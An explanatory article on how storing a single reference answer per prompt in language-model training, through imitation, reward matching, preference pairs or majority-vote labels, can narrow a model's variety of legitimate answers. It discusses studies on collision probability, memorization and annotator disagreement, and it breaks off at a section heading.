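# Training on a single reference answer and the loss of legitimate diversity in language models

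## One reference answer per prompt, and the variety it can leave out

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore has a distribution over possible answers to any prompt, and two people who type the same question can receive different answers.

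Developers shape this distribution with examples. For most prompts in their training data, they store a single *reference answer*, which the model is trained to imitate or match. Yet many prompts have several good answers. An article can have more than one fair summary, and thoughtful people disagree about moral and political questions. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, warn that with one response per prompt, a model may be trained repeatedly on the same plausible kind of answer and rarely on the others. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that the standard methods for fitting models to human preferences may make the models less representative of the values and views people actually hold.

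### How a reference answer enters training

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and more such questions. The second phase, *post-training*, turns the base model into an assistant that replies "Paris". Post-training can use a reference answer as text to imitate, as a target the model is rewarded for matching, or as the preferred answer in a pair.

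Training a model to imitate reference answers is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Engineers give the model a prompt with its reference answer and adjust the model's parameters to make each token of the reference more probable. The calculation covers only the reference, so the training example contains no information about other answers that would have been just as good. Lambert counts about 10,000 examples in the early recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) and about a million in Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024.

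In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers. A rule or a second model gives each answer a numerical score, the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a task has a stored answer, the rule can simply compare the model's answer with it. In a typical setup, used in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a program extracts the final answer from the model's response and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the stored answer once both are in the same format, and 0 otherwise. The model can reach the answer by any route, so a reference used this way constrains much less of the text than imitation does.

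*Preference training* starts from judgements of which of two answers to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers train a *reward model* to predict those judgements and then use its scores as the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes preference training, where a learned model of taste judges the answers, from exact-match reward, where a program such as a unit test does.

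The chosen answer in a pair serves as a reference, and often no human picks it. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a recipe in which 20 outside models and early versions of the model being trained write candidate answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The candidate with the highest average score becomes the chosen answer, and one of the others becomes the rejected answer.

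*Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that includes all of these uses. It lists about 2.3 million examples for imitation, 200,000 preference pairs and roughly 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts for the "Think" models. A maths answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. For some chat prompts, a second model compares the response with a reference and gives a score from 0 to 1. The developers also found that the same text can have opposite effects depending on how it is used. Training a 7-billion-parameter version to imitate the chosen answers from their preference pairs lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training it instead to prefer those answers to much weaker ones raised the score to 72.9. These scores measure ability, not variety, but they are a good reason to consider each use of a reference separately.

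Reinforcement learning often comes with a brake. A model that chases reward can drift far from where it began, so engineers may subtract a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the *starting model*, meaning the model as it stood when the training stage began. (Papers call the starting model the "reference policy", which has nothing to do with a reference answer.) Training then maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

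where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets the price. Take a starting model that gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. A trained model that gives only A lies at a divergence of ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. The exact-match setup described above had a β of 0.001, which would put the charge for losing B entirely at about 0.0005, against a reward of 1 for a match. The *Olmo 3* team dropped the penalty altogether. A high β can hold a model near its starting variety; nobody should assume that a given developer has set one.

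### Why developers store one answer

Much of machine learning developed around questions with a single right answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives the example "Does this image contain a bird?" Several annotators answer, the majority vote becomes the "gold" label, and the minority's votes are dropped from the data. Plank accepts this where people largely agree but objects to it for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Researchers use the single label both to train the model and to grade it, so the minority reading affects neither. Amin and colleagues call one response per prompt a "quiet convention", natural for classification but a poor fit for open-ended writing.

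Language data also usually came with one reference answer per prompt. In natural conversation, each message gets one reply, as *deltaBLEU* (2015) points out, and asking writers to invent alternatives is more questionable for subjective conversation than for translation. Even translation test sets usually had one reference, according to *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018). BLEU scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with human translations. The same translations from one English–Finnish system scored 22.04 against a single reference and 25.25 against two.

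Relying on a single reference is a bigger problem in dialogue. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) describes a diner who asks for the check. The system promised to fetch it and come right back, and human raters gave that reply an average of 5. The reply scored only 0.03 on a version of BLEU when compared with the one stored reply, which asked how everything had been, but 0.33 when compared with several human replies. Agreement between automatic scores and human judgement rose sharply up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight, so a handful of references was enough to cover the range of good replies to a short message.

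Cost, however, is a reason to collect only one answer per prompt. With money for a fixed number of labels, a developer can buy one answer for each of many prompts or several answers for each of a few. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) tested this choice for search systems, which ranked results best when the labels covered as many queries as possible, with one relevant passage each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), a study of how panels of annotators label items, found similarly that spreading the budget across more items did better in all 15 comparisons, significantly so in 14. A second label on the same item still helped. On one dataset, the first label cut prediction error by 0.58 units and the second cut it by another 0.22.

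These findings justify one label per item for ranking and prediction, but they come from settings where every label costs about the same. With language models, costs are often less even. Amin and colleagues observe that a good prompt may need a human author or a licence, while a model can write further responses for almost nothing. They find that keeping more than one response per prompt is worthwhile when responses to the same prompt vary a lot compared with the variation between prompts, and when an extra response costs much less than an extra prompt. Both conditions plausibly hold for much open-ended writing, and where they do, the cost argument for a single reference is weak.

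Using a single reference answer still makes scoring easy. An exact-match check is fast and consistent, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about audio, therefore accepted any response that contained the reference phrase. Under exact match, "The child is in a quiet indoor room" would have scored zero against the reference "Quiet indoor room". Using a model to judge similarity to the reference allows more variation in wording, but the reward still depends on one answer. When *ARES* (2026) compared several reward designs for open-ended tasks, similarity to a reference gave the best score on a health benchmark, 50.13, but the worst average across benchmarks.

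### Error, equally good answers and disagreement

Some of the variety that a single reference answer leaves out is *error*. If you ask a hundred people to name the capital of Italy, a few may type "Milan" because they don't know the answer or aren't paying attention. A training set loses nothing when a majority vote removes those answers.

Other prompts have *equally correct alternatives*, such as two valid proofs of a theorem or two faithful summaries of an article. To count the divisors of 196, one person might list them (1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 28, 49, 98, 196), while another might factor the number into 2² × 7² and calculate (2 + 1) × (2 + 1). Both get nine. A model that always uses the second method doesn't mislead anyone, but it leaves out the first, which some readers would find easier.

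*Reasonable disagreement* concerns questions that no such check can settle. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. For example, the question of whether a state should make voting compulsory has reasonable answers but no correct one. *Legitimate diversity* means variation among correct alternatives or among reasonable views. How much of it a model ought to preserve is both a moral and a technical question.

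Real annotations mix differences of interpretation with mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models what an annotator believes to be the right label as a shared truth plus a personal interpretation, and adds a separate term for mistakes in expressing that belief. A single ground truth makes sense when the personal term is negligible, but often it isn't. Plank cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who asked people whether one sentence follows from another and found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. Separating personal interpretation from mistakes is hard in practice. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to do it by having annotators explain their labels and then check whether the explanations hold up, but concedes that the field has neither a settled theory nor a consistent procedure for this.

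The type of task is a rough guide to how much answers should vary. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort prompts into eight categories according to which differences matter. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should get the same answer every time, whereas "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers. Answers to a maths problem should reach the same result but can use different methods, riddles should differ in their creative elements, and advice can draw on different perspectives. In a small study with 22 annotators, the judgements of people who used these categories closely matched those of people who relied on their own sense of a "meaningful" difference (a correlation of 0.90). On this view, pushing for variety everywhere would be a mistake, because a model that varied its account of a historical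 event just to avoid repetition could misreport it.

### A question that divides people 60 to 40

Suppose 60% of people would defend answer A to the voting question and 40% would defend answer B. Two people picked at random both defend A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both defend B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree with probability 0.52.

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) apply this measure to models and call it *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. Its inverse is the *effective number of answers*, the number of equally likely answers that would give the same collision probability. In this example it is 1/0.52, or 1.92, compared with 2 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Ecologists use the same calculation to count species, and political scientists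 use it to count parties.

| Share giving A | Share giving B | Chance that two answers agree | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.625 | 1.60 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model that moves down this table during training undergoes *diversity collapse*, which many papers call "mode collapse". The measure ignores which answer is more common, so a model that gives A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time also scores 1.92. Random errors raise the number as readily as good alternatives do. Long answers almost never match word for word, so for prose or code Skobelev and colleagues replace exact matching with a graded score of how similar two answers are. The result then depends on how similarity is defined.

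### Where variety can exist

The effective number measures variety across repeated answers from one model, but a single answer can also contain variety if it sets out the cases for both A and B. Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if a single answer presents the whole range of reasonable views, and distributionally pluralistic if the model gives each view as often as some population holds it. Their third type, a steerable model, adopts a perspective when a user asks for it. A model can have either of the first two properties without the other. If it writes the same balanced essay a hundred times, its effective number of answers is 1, yet every reader learns about B. A model that argues for A in 60 replies and for B in 40 matches a population split 60 to 40, but each reader sees only one side.

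If 60 of a hundred different models always defend A and the other 40 always defend B, each model has no variety, but a person who consults two at random meets disagreement as often as in the population. If all hundred learned from similar data and defend A, the variety between models is lost too. Jain and colleagues study sameness within a model separately from sameness between models, though they expect that reducing the first may also reduce the second.

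Variety *among the people who use the models* matters most to a society, and it doesn't follow automatically from the other kinds of variety. Readers can reject what a model tells them. They can also converge even while each of them benefits. Skobelev and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike.

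### Sampled and selected references

Suppose a developer wants one reference answer for each of 1,000 questions that all divide people 60 to 40. The developer could ask one randomly chosen person per question and get *sampled references*, of which about 600 would match the majority view and 400 the minority view. Or the developer could poll everyone, store the most common answer to each question, and get *selected references*, all 1,000 of which would match the majority view. Both datasets hold one answer per prompt, and nobody could tell from a single entry which kind of dataset it came from.

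Answers can also be selected without a vote, either by keeping the one with the highest score, as in the preference recipe above, or by taking every answer from one teacher model. *Olmo 3* takes the chosen answers in its "Think" preference pairs from a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Each such answer is a random draw from the teacher's distribution, which may not resemble the range of answers people would give. Amin and colleagues show mathematically that keeping random responses from a pool of candidates preserves the pool's distribution on average, while keeping the highest-scoring ones shifts the data toward the kind of answer the scorer favours. Generating more candidates doesn't remove this shift and can increase it.

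A model trained to imitate sampled references can in principle learn the 60/40 split, because across many examples it does best by matching the frequencies in its training data. Selected references contain no B, so a model can't learn it from them. Reward and preference training have different objectives, and they could narrow a model's answers even when the references were a fair sample. The evidence therefore has to show whether trained models give uniform answers and, if they do, whether the loss comes from storing one answer, from how developers choose that answer, or from the training objective. It also has to show how much of the lost diversity was legitimate.

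## Learning to imitate one sampled answer

If each of the 1,000 questions is paired with one randomly chosen person's answer, a model trained to imitate those answers can learn the 60/40 split between A and B. It can also become nearly certain of A on some questions and of B on the rest. The outcome depends on how the training loss treats frequencies and how closely the model fits each individual example.

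### How imitation recovers a 60/40 split

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the *cross-entropy loss*. At each position in the reference answer, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference's next token. The loss is 0.105 for a probability of 0.9, 0.693 for 0.5 and 4.605 for 0.01. The loss for the whole answer is the sum over all positions. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) describes the target at each position as "one-hot", meaning that it gives probability 1 to the reference's token and 0 to every other token.

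Each training step then adjusts the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. The score of the reference's token rises in proportion to one minus its current probability, and the score of every other token falls in proportion to its own probability. Suppose the answer is a single token, A or B, and the model currently gives A with probability p. A stored A pushes the score for A up by 1 − p, and a stored B pushes it down by p. If 60% of the references are A, the pushes cancel when

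0.6 × (1 − p) = 0.4 × p

which gives p = 0.6. A model that starts at 90% for A gets an average push of 0.06 upwards and 0.36 downwards, so it moves back towards the split. The B examples are fewer, but each one pushes much harder.

The *log score* shows the same thing. It is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the answer a person chose. This is the loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. A model that gives A 60% of the time, as people do, has an average score of 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.673. A model that gives A 99% of the time averages 0.6 × ln 0.99 + 0.4 × ln 0.01 = −1.848. The second model scores lower because it loses 4.605 every time a person answers B, though it loses almost nothing when a person answers A.

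Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines S(P, Q) as the expected score of a forecast P when outcomes follow the distribution Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P, so that no forecast does better on average than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The log score is strictly proper. Forecasting tournaments use such rules to reward honest probabilities. Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Under the log score, a model's expected shortfall from the best possible score is the KL divergence from the population to the model, which for the 99% model is 1.848 − 0.673 = 1.175.

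Gneiting and Raftery also explain why a sample is enough. Parameters chosen to maximize the average of a strictly proper score over independent draws approach the true parameters as the number of draws grows. Cross-entropy training is one example. The draws don't all have to come from one prompt, because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If nothing in the wording of the 1,000 questions predicts which answer the sampled person gave, a model that responds to them alike does best by giving A 60% of the time on each. The model can also learn that some topics divide people 60/40 and others 90/10, if it sees enough questions of each kind.

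### When the model memorizes the stored answers

A large model can tell the 1,000 questions apart, which changes the optimum. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, consider training with one fixed target per prompt and no limit on what the model can represent. The loss is then lowest when the model gives each stored answer probability one. Such a model has an average log score of 0 on the training data, higher than the −0.673 of a model whose probabilities match the true split.

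The memorizing model's advantage disappears with new people. Suppose it gives 99% to whichever answer its training data held for a question. A new respondent agrees with that stored answer with probability 0.52, so the average score is 0.52 × ln 0.99 + 0.48 × ln 0.01 = −2.216. That is worse than saying A 99% of the time on every question. The memorizing model prefers A on about 600 questions and B on about 400, so it doesn't over-represent the majority view. But it loses the variety within each question, where its effective number of answers is 1.02 instead of 1.92. Amin and colleagues warn about this "mode lottery", in which a single random draw decides which view survives.

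How close a real model comes to memorizing its training answers depends mostly on how many times it sees them. Developers call one pass through the data an epoch. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent recipes use two epochs for Olmo 3, two to three for DeepSeek-R1, and 15 for LIMO, a small curated reasoning set. To test repetition directly, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model for 51,200 updates in every run, using either 51,200 worked solutions seen once or fewer solutions seen repeatedly.

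On a sample of the training data, the model's most probable token matched the reference 75.7% of the time after one epoch, 98.0% after 16 and 100% after 32. The training loss fell towards zero, while the loss on held-out solutions rose. The model's probabilities on those held-out solutions also became more concentrated, so the narrowing extended beyond the prompts it had memorized.

By the usual standards this is overfitting, but average accuracy on hard maths and science benchmarks rose from 17.2% after one epoch to 38.8% after 32. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in several attempts rose from 40.1% to 73.7%. The gains are partly because models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. A developer who watches benchmark scores might therefore choose a training recipe that makes the model memorize, but these benchmark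 questions have one right answer each, so the gains don't show that repetition is harmless where several answers are good.

Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that cross-entropy training on a small dataset concentrates the model on the few responses it has seen, so it neglects rare patterns in the new data and forgets some of the variety it learned in pretraining. They found that models from several families produced less varied output after fine-tuning. However, an OpenAI model wrote the answers in their main dataset, Alpaca, so some of that narrowing may be accurate imitation of a narrow source.

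### When a second answer is worth its cost

Storing more than one answer per prompt makes the lottery less extreme. Amin and colleagues work out by how much. The average loss on a training set is an estimate of the loss over all prompts and all the answers people might give, and a different sample would give a different estimate. With N prompts and K randomly drawn answers to each, the variance of the estimate is

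V(prompt) / N + V(answer) / (N × K)

V(prompt) measures how much the average loss differs between prompts, and V(answer) measures how much the loss differs between answers to the same prompt. Using more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term, so adding more helps less once most of the variation comes from differences between prompts.

If a prompt costs C(p) and each answer costs C(r), a fixed budget buys fewer prompts as K goes up. Minimizing the variance under that constraint gives the best number of answers per prompt:

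K* = √[ (V(answer) / V(prompt)) × (C(p) / C(r)) ]

If both variances are 1, and each prompt uses 10 units of the developer's 2,860-unit budget while each answer uses 1, the formula gives K* = √10, or about 3.2.

| Answers per prompt | Prompts the budget buys | Variance from prompts | Variance from answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.0077 |
| 3 | 220 | 0.0045 | 0.0015 | 0.0061 |
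| 10 | 143 | 0.0070 | 0.0007 | 0.0077 |

Using three answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by about a fifth. Using ten is no better than using one, because the developer gave up 117 prompts to get the extra answers.

K* is above 1 whenever V(answer) / V(prompt) is greater than C(r) / C(p). But the number of answers must be whole, and a second answer is worth buying only when the variance ratio is greater than 2 × C(r) / C(p), which is 0.2 at the prices in the example. Amin and colleagues estimated the variance ratio for four datasets. It was 1.10 for programming contests and 0.75 for an instruction-following set called Gold, but only 0.14 for UltraFeedback and 0.12 for Nectar, two collections of general instructions and dialogue. At the example's prices, a second answer would be worth buying for the first two datasets but not for UltraFeedback or Nectar.

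In a simulation with a known true distribution, the formula predicted a best K of 5.3, and the test loss was lowest at 6 to 8. The experiments on language models didn't count extra answers against a budget. With the same prompts throughout, adding a second random answer lowered the loss on held-out references by 10.1% for the programming contests, 2.6% for Gold, 1.3% for UltraFeedback and 1.8% for Nectar. The order of these gains roughly follows the variance ratios. The small gains on UltraFeedback and Nectar don't contradict the advice to collect more prompts there, because the experiments didn't compare extra answers with extra prompts.

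The broadest test used 800 training prompts from Gold and seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 16 random answers per prompt. For every model, held-out loss fell with each increase in the number of answers. Going from 1 answer to 16 reduced it by 0.071 to 0.160 per token. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it fell from 1.556 to 1.441, which makes each token of an unseen reference about 12% more probable on average. All runs had the same number of training updates, so runs with one answer per prompt repeated each answer about 16 times as often as runs with 16. Some of the gain may therefore come from less repetition, which fits the account of memorization above.

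On this dataset, training on 16 answers rather than one random answer brought the Llama model's output slightly closer to the held-out references but did not make it more varied. Amin and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from the model and measured how far apart they were in meaning. The average distance was 0.301 after training on one random answer and 0.287 after training on 16.

All of these results rely on choosing candidates at random, which preserves the pool's distribution on average, unlike keeping the best-scoring ones. A larger K only reduces the variance of the training signal, in proportion to 1/K. Amin and colleagues show that if a model wrote the candidates, the gap between its distribution and that of human answers remains however many candidates the developer keeps. Small open models wrote the Gold answers, so the seven-model result concerns fit to those models, not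 to the variety of human answers.

Near-duplicate prompts can partly substitute for extra answers. People ask the same thing in many ways, so a dataset might hold four paraphrases of a question, each with its own sampled answer. The model then effectively sees four answers to one question. To test this, Amin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,000 items, each with four phrasings and four different answers per phrasing. Training on one phrasing with one answer gave a held-out loss of 1.691. The loss was nearly the same for one phrasing with four answers (1.622) and four phrasings with one distinct answer each (1.616).

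When the four phrasings came with nearly identical answers, the loss was 1.630, which is 0.014 higher than with varied answers. The similar answers still gave about four fifths of the improvement over a single pair, so most of the improvement came from having more training text and the rest from the variety of the answers. Amin and colleagues take the 0.014 difference as proof that paraphrases help only by revealing new kinds of answers, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

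### Noise and the chance that two answers agree

Skobelev and colleagues compare the variety of models and people more directly than loss does. They use the *collision ratio*, which is the chance that two of the model's answers to a prompt match, divided by the chance that two answers from the target population match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the population, a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective answers, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied. On the 60/40 question, a model that gives A 99% of the time has a ratio of 0.980 / 0.52 = 1.89.

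Suppose a developer could repeat the whole process of sampling data and training a model many times. Skobelev and colleagues show that the average collision ratio would then be

1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 × alignment) / C

where C is the population's own chance of agreement. The variance is the scatter of the model's probabilities from one training run to another, added up over the possible answers. The bias is the gap between the model's average probabilities and the population's. Alignment multiplies the bias for each answer by that answer's share of the population and adds up the results, so it is positive when the model puts too much weight on common answers.

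The formula shows that the memorizing model's loss of variety comes entirely from variance. Over many repetitions of sampling and training, a given question would draw A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so the model's average probabilities are right and its bias is zero. But each run produces a model that always gives the same answer to that question, so the variance is 0.24 for each answer, or 0.48 in total. Adding this to 0.52 gives 1, so two answers from the same trained model always agree.

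If a model perfectly reproduced the frequencies of K sampled answers per question, its variance would be 0.48 / K, which gives the values in the table.

| Sampled answers per question | Chance that two of the model's answers agree | Collision ratio | Questions on which B never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.46 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 13% |
| 16 | 0.55 | 1.06 | under 0.1% |

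Real models share what they learn between questions, so they usually do better than this even with one answer each.

A bias can push the ratio either way. Before it learns anything, a model that starts at 90/10 has a positive alignment term and a ratio of 0.82 / 0.52 = 1.58. A model that starts at 50/50 puts too little weight on the common answer, so its alignment term is negative. That term outweighs the squared bias, and the ratio is 0.96. Skobelev and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on limited data has no built-in direction. This is correct as algebra, but two of the three terms can only raise the ratio. If a model is unbiased, any remaining noise makes it more repetitive than the population.

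They also prove that the model's and the population's chances of agreement differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. The proof treats two draws as a single draw of a pair. The average of any similarity score between 0 and 1 can differ by no more than the distributions of pairs do, and a standard inequality uses the divergence to limit that difference. The divergence is also the model's shortfall in log score, so a model whose loss is close enough to the best possible must have about the right variety. For example, a model that gives A 65% of the time instead of 60% has a shortfall of 0.0054, so its chance of agreement can be off by at most 0.073, and it is actually off by 0.025.

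The guarantee weakens quickly as answers get longer, because the shortfall adds up over tokens. Once the total passes 1, the bound no longer limits the difference. A 300-token answer would need an average shortfall below 0.0033 per token to stay under that limit. The improvements that Amin and colleagues found from extra answers were more than 20 times that size, so their models trained on one answer could still have been far too uniform or too varied. Only measurement can show whether this happens with essays and programs.

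### Synthetic languages, surveys and programs

Skobelev and colleagues first checked the decomposition on two artificial languages whose true next-token probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes so that they could measure the scatter between runs. In one language, the models started from random settings, and their output was too varied with the least data and too repetitive at most larger sizes. In the other, the models started with a strong preference for 32 common tokens. With 500 training sequences, two sampled tokens matched about four and a half times as often as they should have. Nearly all of that excess was variance, and it shrank with more data.

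For the survey experiment, Skobelev and colleagues used opinion questions on which real people had disagreed. They took 376 from the General Social Survey (GSS), a survey of American adults that began in 1972, 44 from the American National Election Studies (ANES) and 53 from the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers many countries. Each prompt listed a person's traits, such as age, sex, region and education, followed by the question and lettered options. The reference was the letter that one real respondent with those traits had chosen. The researchers fine-tuned four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the chance that two sampled answers would match with the share of pairs of real respondents who gave the same answer, using groups of at least 60 people.

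Before fine-tuning, three of the four models were far too uniform, with median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level, at 0.99 to 1.10. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys, and with the full data the medians were between 0.99 and 1.02. Fine-tuning also moved probability to the right options, which the ratio alone can't show. For the typical group and question, the share of probability on the wrong options fell from between 32% and 76% to between 6% and 11%. The ratios stayed close to 1 when the researchers compared the models with respondents whose answers weren't used in training.

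Fine-tuning on a small sample could reduce variety, though. Qwen3.5-2B began the GSS experiment with almost exactly the human level of variety, but a small amount of fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 before more data brought it back down. A developer who stopped at that point would have halved the model's variety, even though the training data was a fair sample of people.

The surveys are not a pure case of one answer per prompt. The full GSS training set has 4.7 million answers, so the same question and the same kind of person often appear together with different replies. At 3,000 examples, however, each GSS question appears only about eight times, mostly with different groups. The models evidently pooled what they learned across similar prompts, much as Amin and colleagues would expect from near-duplicates. Every test question had also appeared in training, so the experiment doesn't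 show how the models would treat a new question.

For longer answers, Skobelev and colleagues used CodeNet, a collection of programs that people submitted to coding contests. They trained the same four models on accepted Python solutions and had each model write 32 programs per problem. To measure how similar two programs were, they converted each into a tree, counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other, and scaled the result so that identical trees score 1. The table compares each model on the same problems before and after training.

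| Model | Collision ratio before | Collision ratio after | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |

Every model moved closer to the human level of variety, two from above and two from below. The Qwen models' extra variety before training is somewhat suspect, because the comparison includes only programs that Python could parse, which excludes most of what those two models wrote. It also doesn't check that the remaining programs solve the problem, whereas all the human programs did. Some of the variety that fine-tuning removed was therefore probably error, so losing it was an improvement. CodeNet has nearly 600 accepted Python solutions per problem on average, so this experiment shows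 what a model can learn from many sampled answers, not from one.

### How far the two studies agree

The two studies agree on the central point, although one warns of a lottery and the other reports that ordinary fine-tuning fixes diversity collapse. An answer drawn at random from a population split 60/40 between A and B is B 40% of the time, and cross-entropy gives B its full weight in training. Storing only one such answer adds noise, which shrinks as the model sees more answers to the same prompt or to similar ones. The procedure does not systematically turn a 60% majority into 99%. Random sampling would not produce the training set that Amin and colleagues describe, which keeps showing the most common or most rewarded kind of answer.

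The two studies differ over how much data is enough, and the kind of prompt matters more here than either study's main result. Survey questions have a handful of options and resemble thousands of other questions, and about 3,000 sampled answers brought four models close to the human level. An open-ended moral question may have few similar questions and many possible answers. If a developer stores one reply to it and trains for 15 epochs, the arithmetic of memorization implies that the model will repeat that reply, whichever side it took. Neither study trains a model on one sampled human answer to each of many dissimilar, contested questions and then measures the variety of the model's answers.

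Both results also depend on whose answers the developer samples. Fine-tuning moves a model towards the distribution behind its data, whether that distribution is broad or narrow. Skobelev and colleagues reached human variety because humans supplied the answers. If the references came from a single teacher model, the same theorem would apply, but the training would lead to the teacher's variety instead.

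## How the reference is chosen

The way a developer chooses reference answers can narrow a dataset before training starts. Suppose 60% of people would answer A and 40% would answer B. A set of 100 references sampled from individuals would contain about 60 As and 40 Bs, but if each reference were chosen by majority vote, all 100 would be A. Keeping only the highest-scoring answer can remove one that most people would give, and using a single teacher model removes any answer that model doesn't write.

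### Majority vote

Real panels are small, which reduces the effect. If three annotators are drawn at random from the 60/40 population, A wins the vote with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, so 100 prompts yield about 65 A and 35 B. With 11 annotators per prompt the expected number of A references is 75, and with 101 it is 98. The more annotators a developer pays for per prompt, the fewer B references the dataset is expected to contain. Even a panel of three loses information, because the stored label is the same whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1.

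In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and, like Plank, objected to treating disagreement as noise. They also describe a shift towards having people check labels proposed by a model. Annotators tend to confirm a plausible suggestion, so some disagreement may be lost before anyone counts votes.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied how majority voting affects HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, all the annotators saw harm but disagreed about its severity, with some choosing "hate speech" and others "offensive".

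The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model often used for classification. They trained the first on the majority labels and the second on *soft labels*, which record the share of votes for each option, so two votes for hate speech and one for offensive became 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output layer for each of 106 annotators and averaged the layers' predictions to classify a new post.

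| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisputed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Disputed posts where the prediction matched a dissenter | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on hate/offensive disputes | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues report that about 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority, and they conclude that neither soft labels nor heads fixed the problem. The 70% figure seems inconsistent with their accuracy scores. If accuracy means agreement with the majority label, as it appears to, 55% to 58% of predictions matched the majority, and more than a tenth were labels that no annotator had chosen. Either figure is weak evidence that the models suppress dissenting labels. When annotators split 2–1, two thirds of their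 labels match the majority, and the models' predictions matched the majority about twice as often as the dissenter. Low accuracy on these posts is also ambiguous, because a prediction that matches the dissenter counts as an error.

The more informative result is that the model trained on majority labels was much more confident in its wrong answers than the model with a head for each annotator. The majority vote had removed the information that annotators disagreed about these posts. Averaging the heads is also a form of aggregation, and Muhumuza and colleagues accept that it can hide minority judgements that individual heads have learned.

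### What keeping the votes achieves

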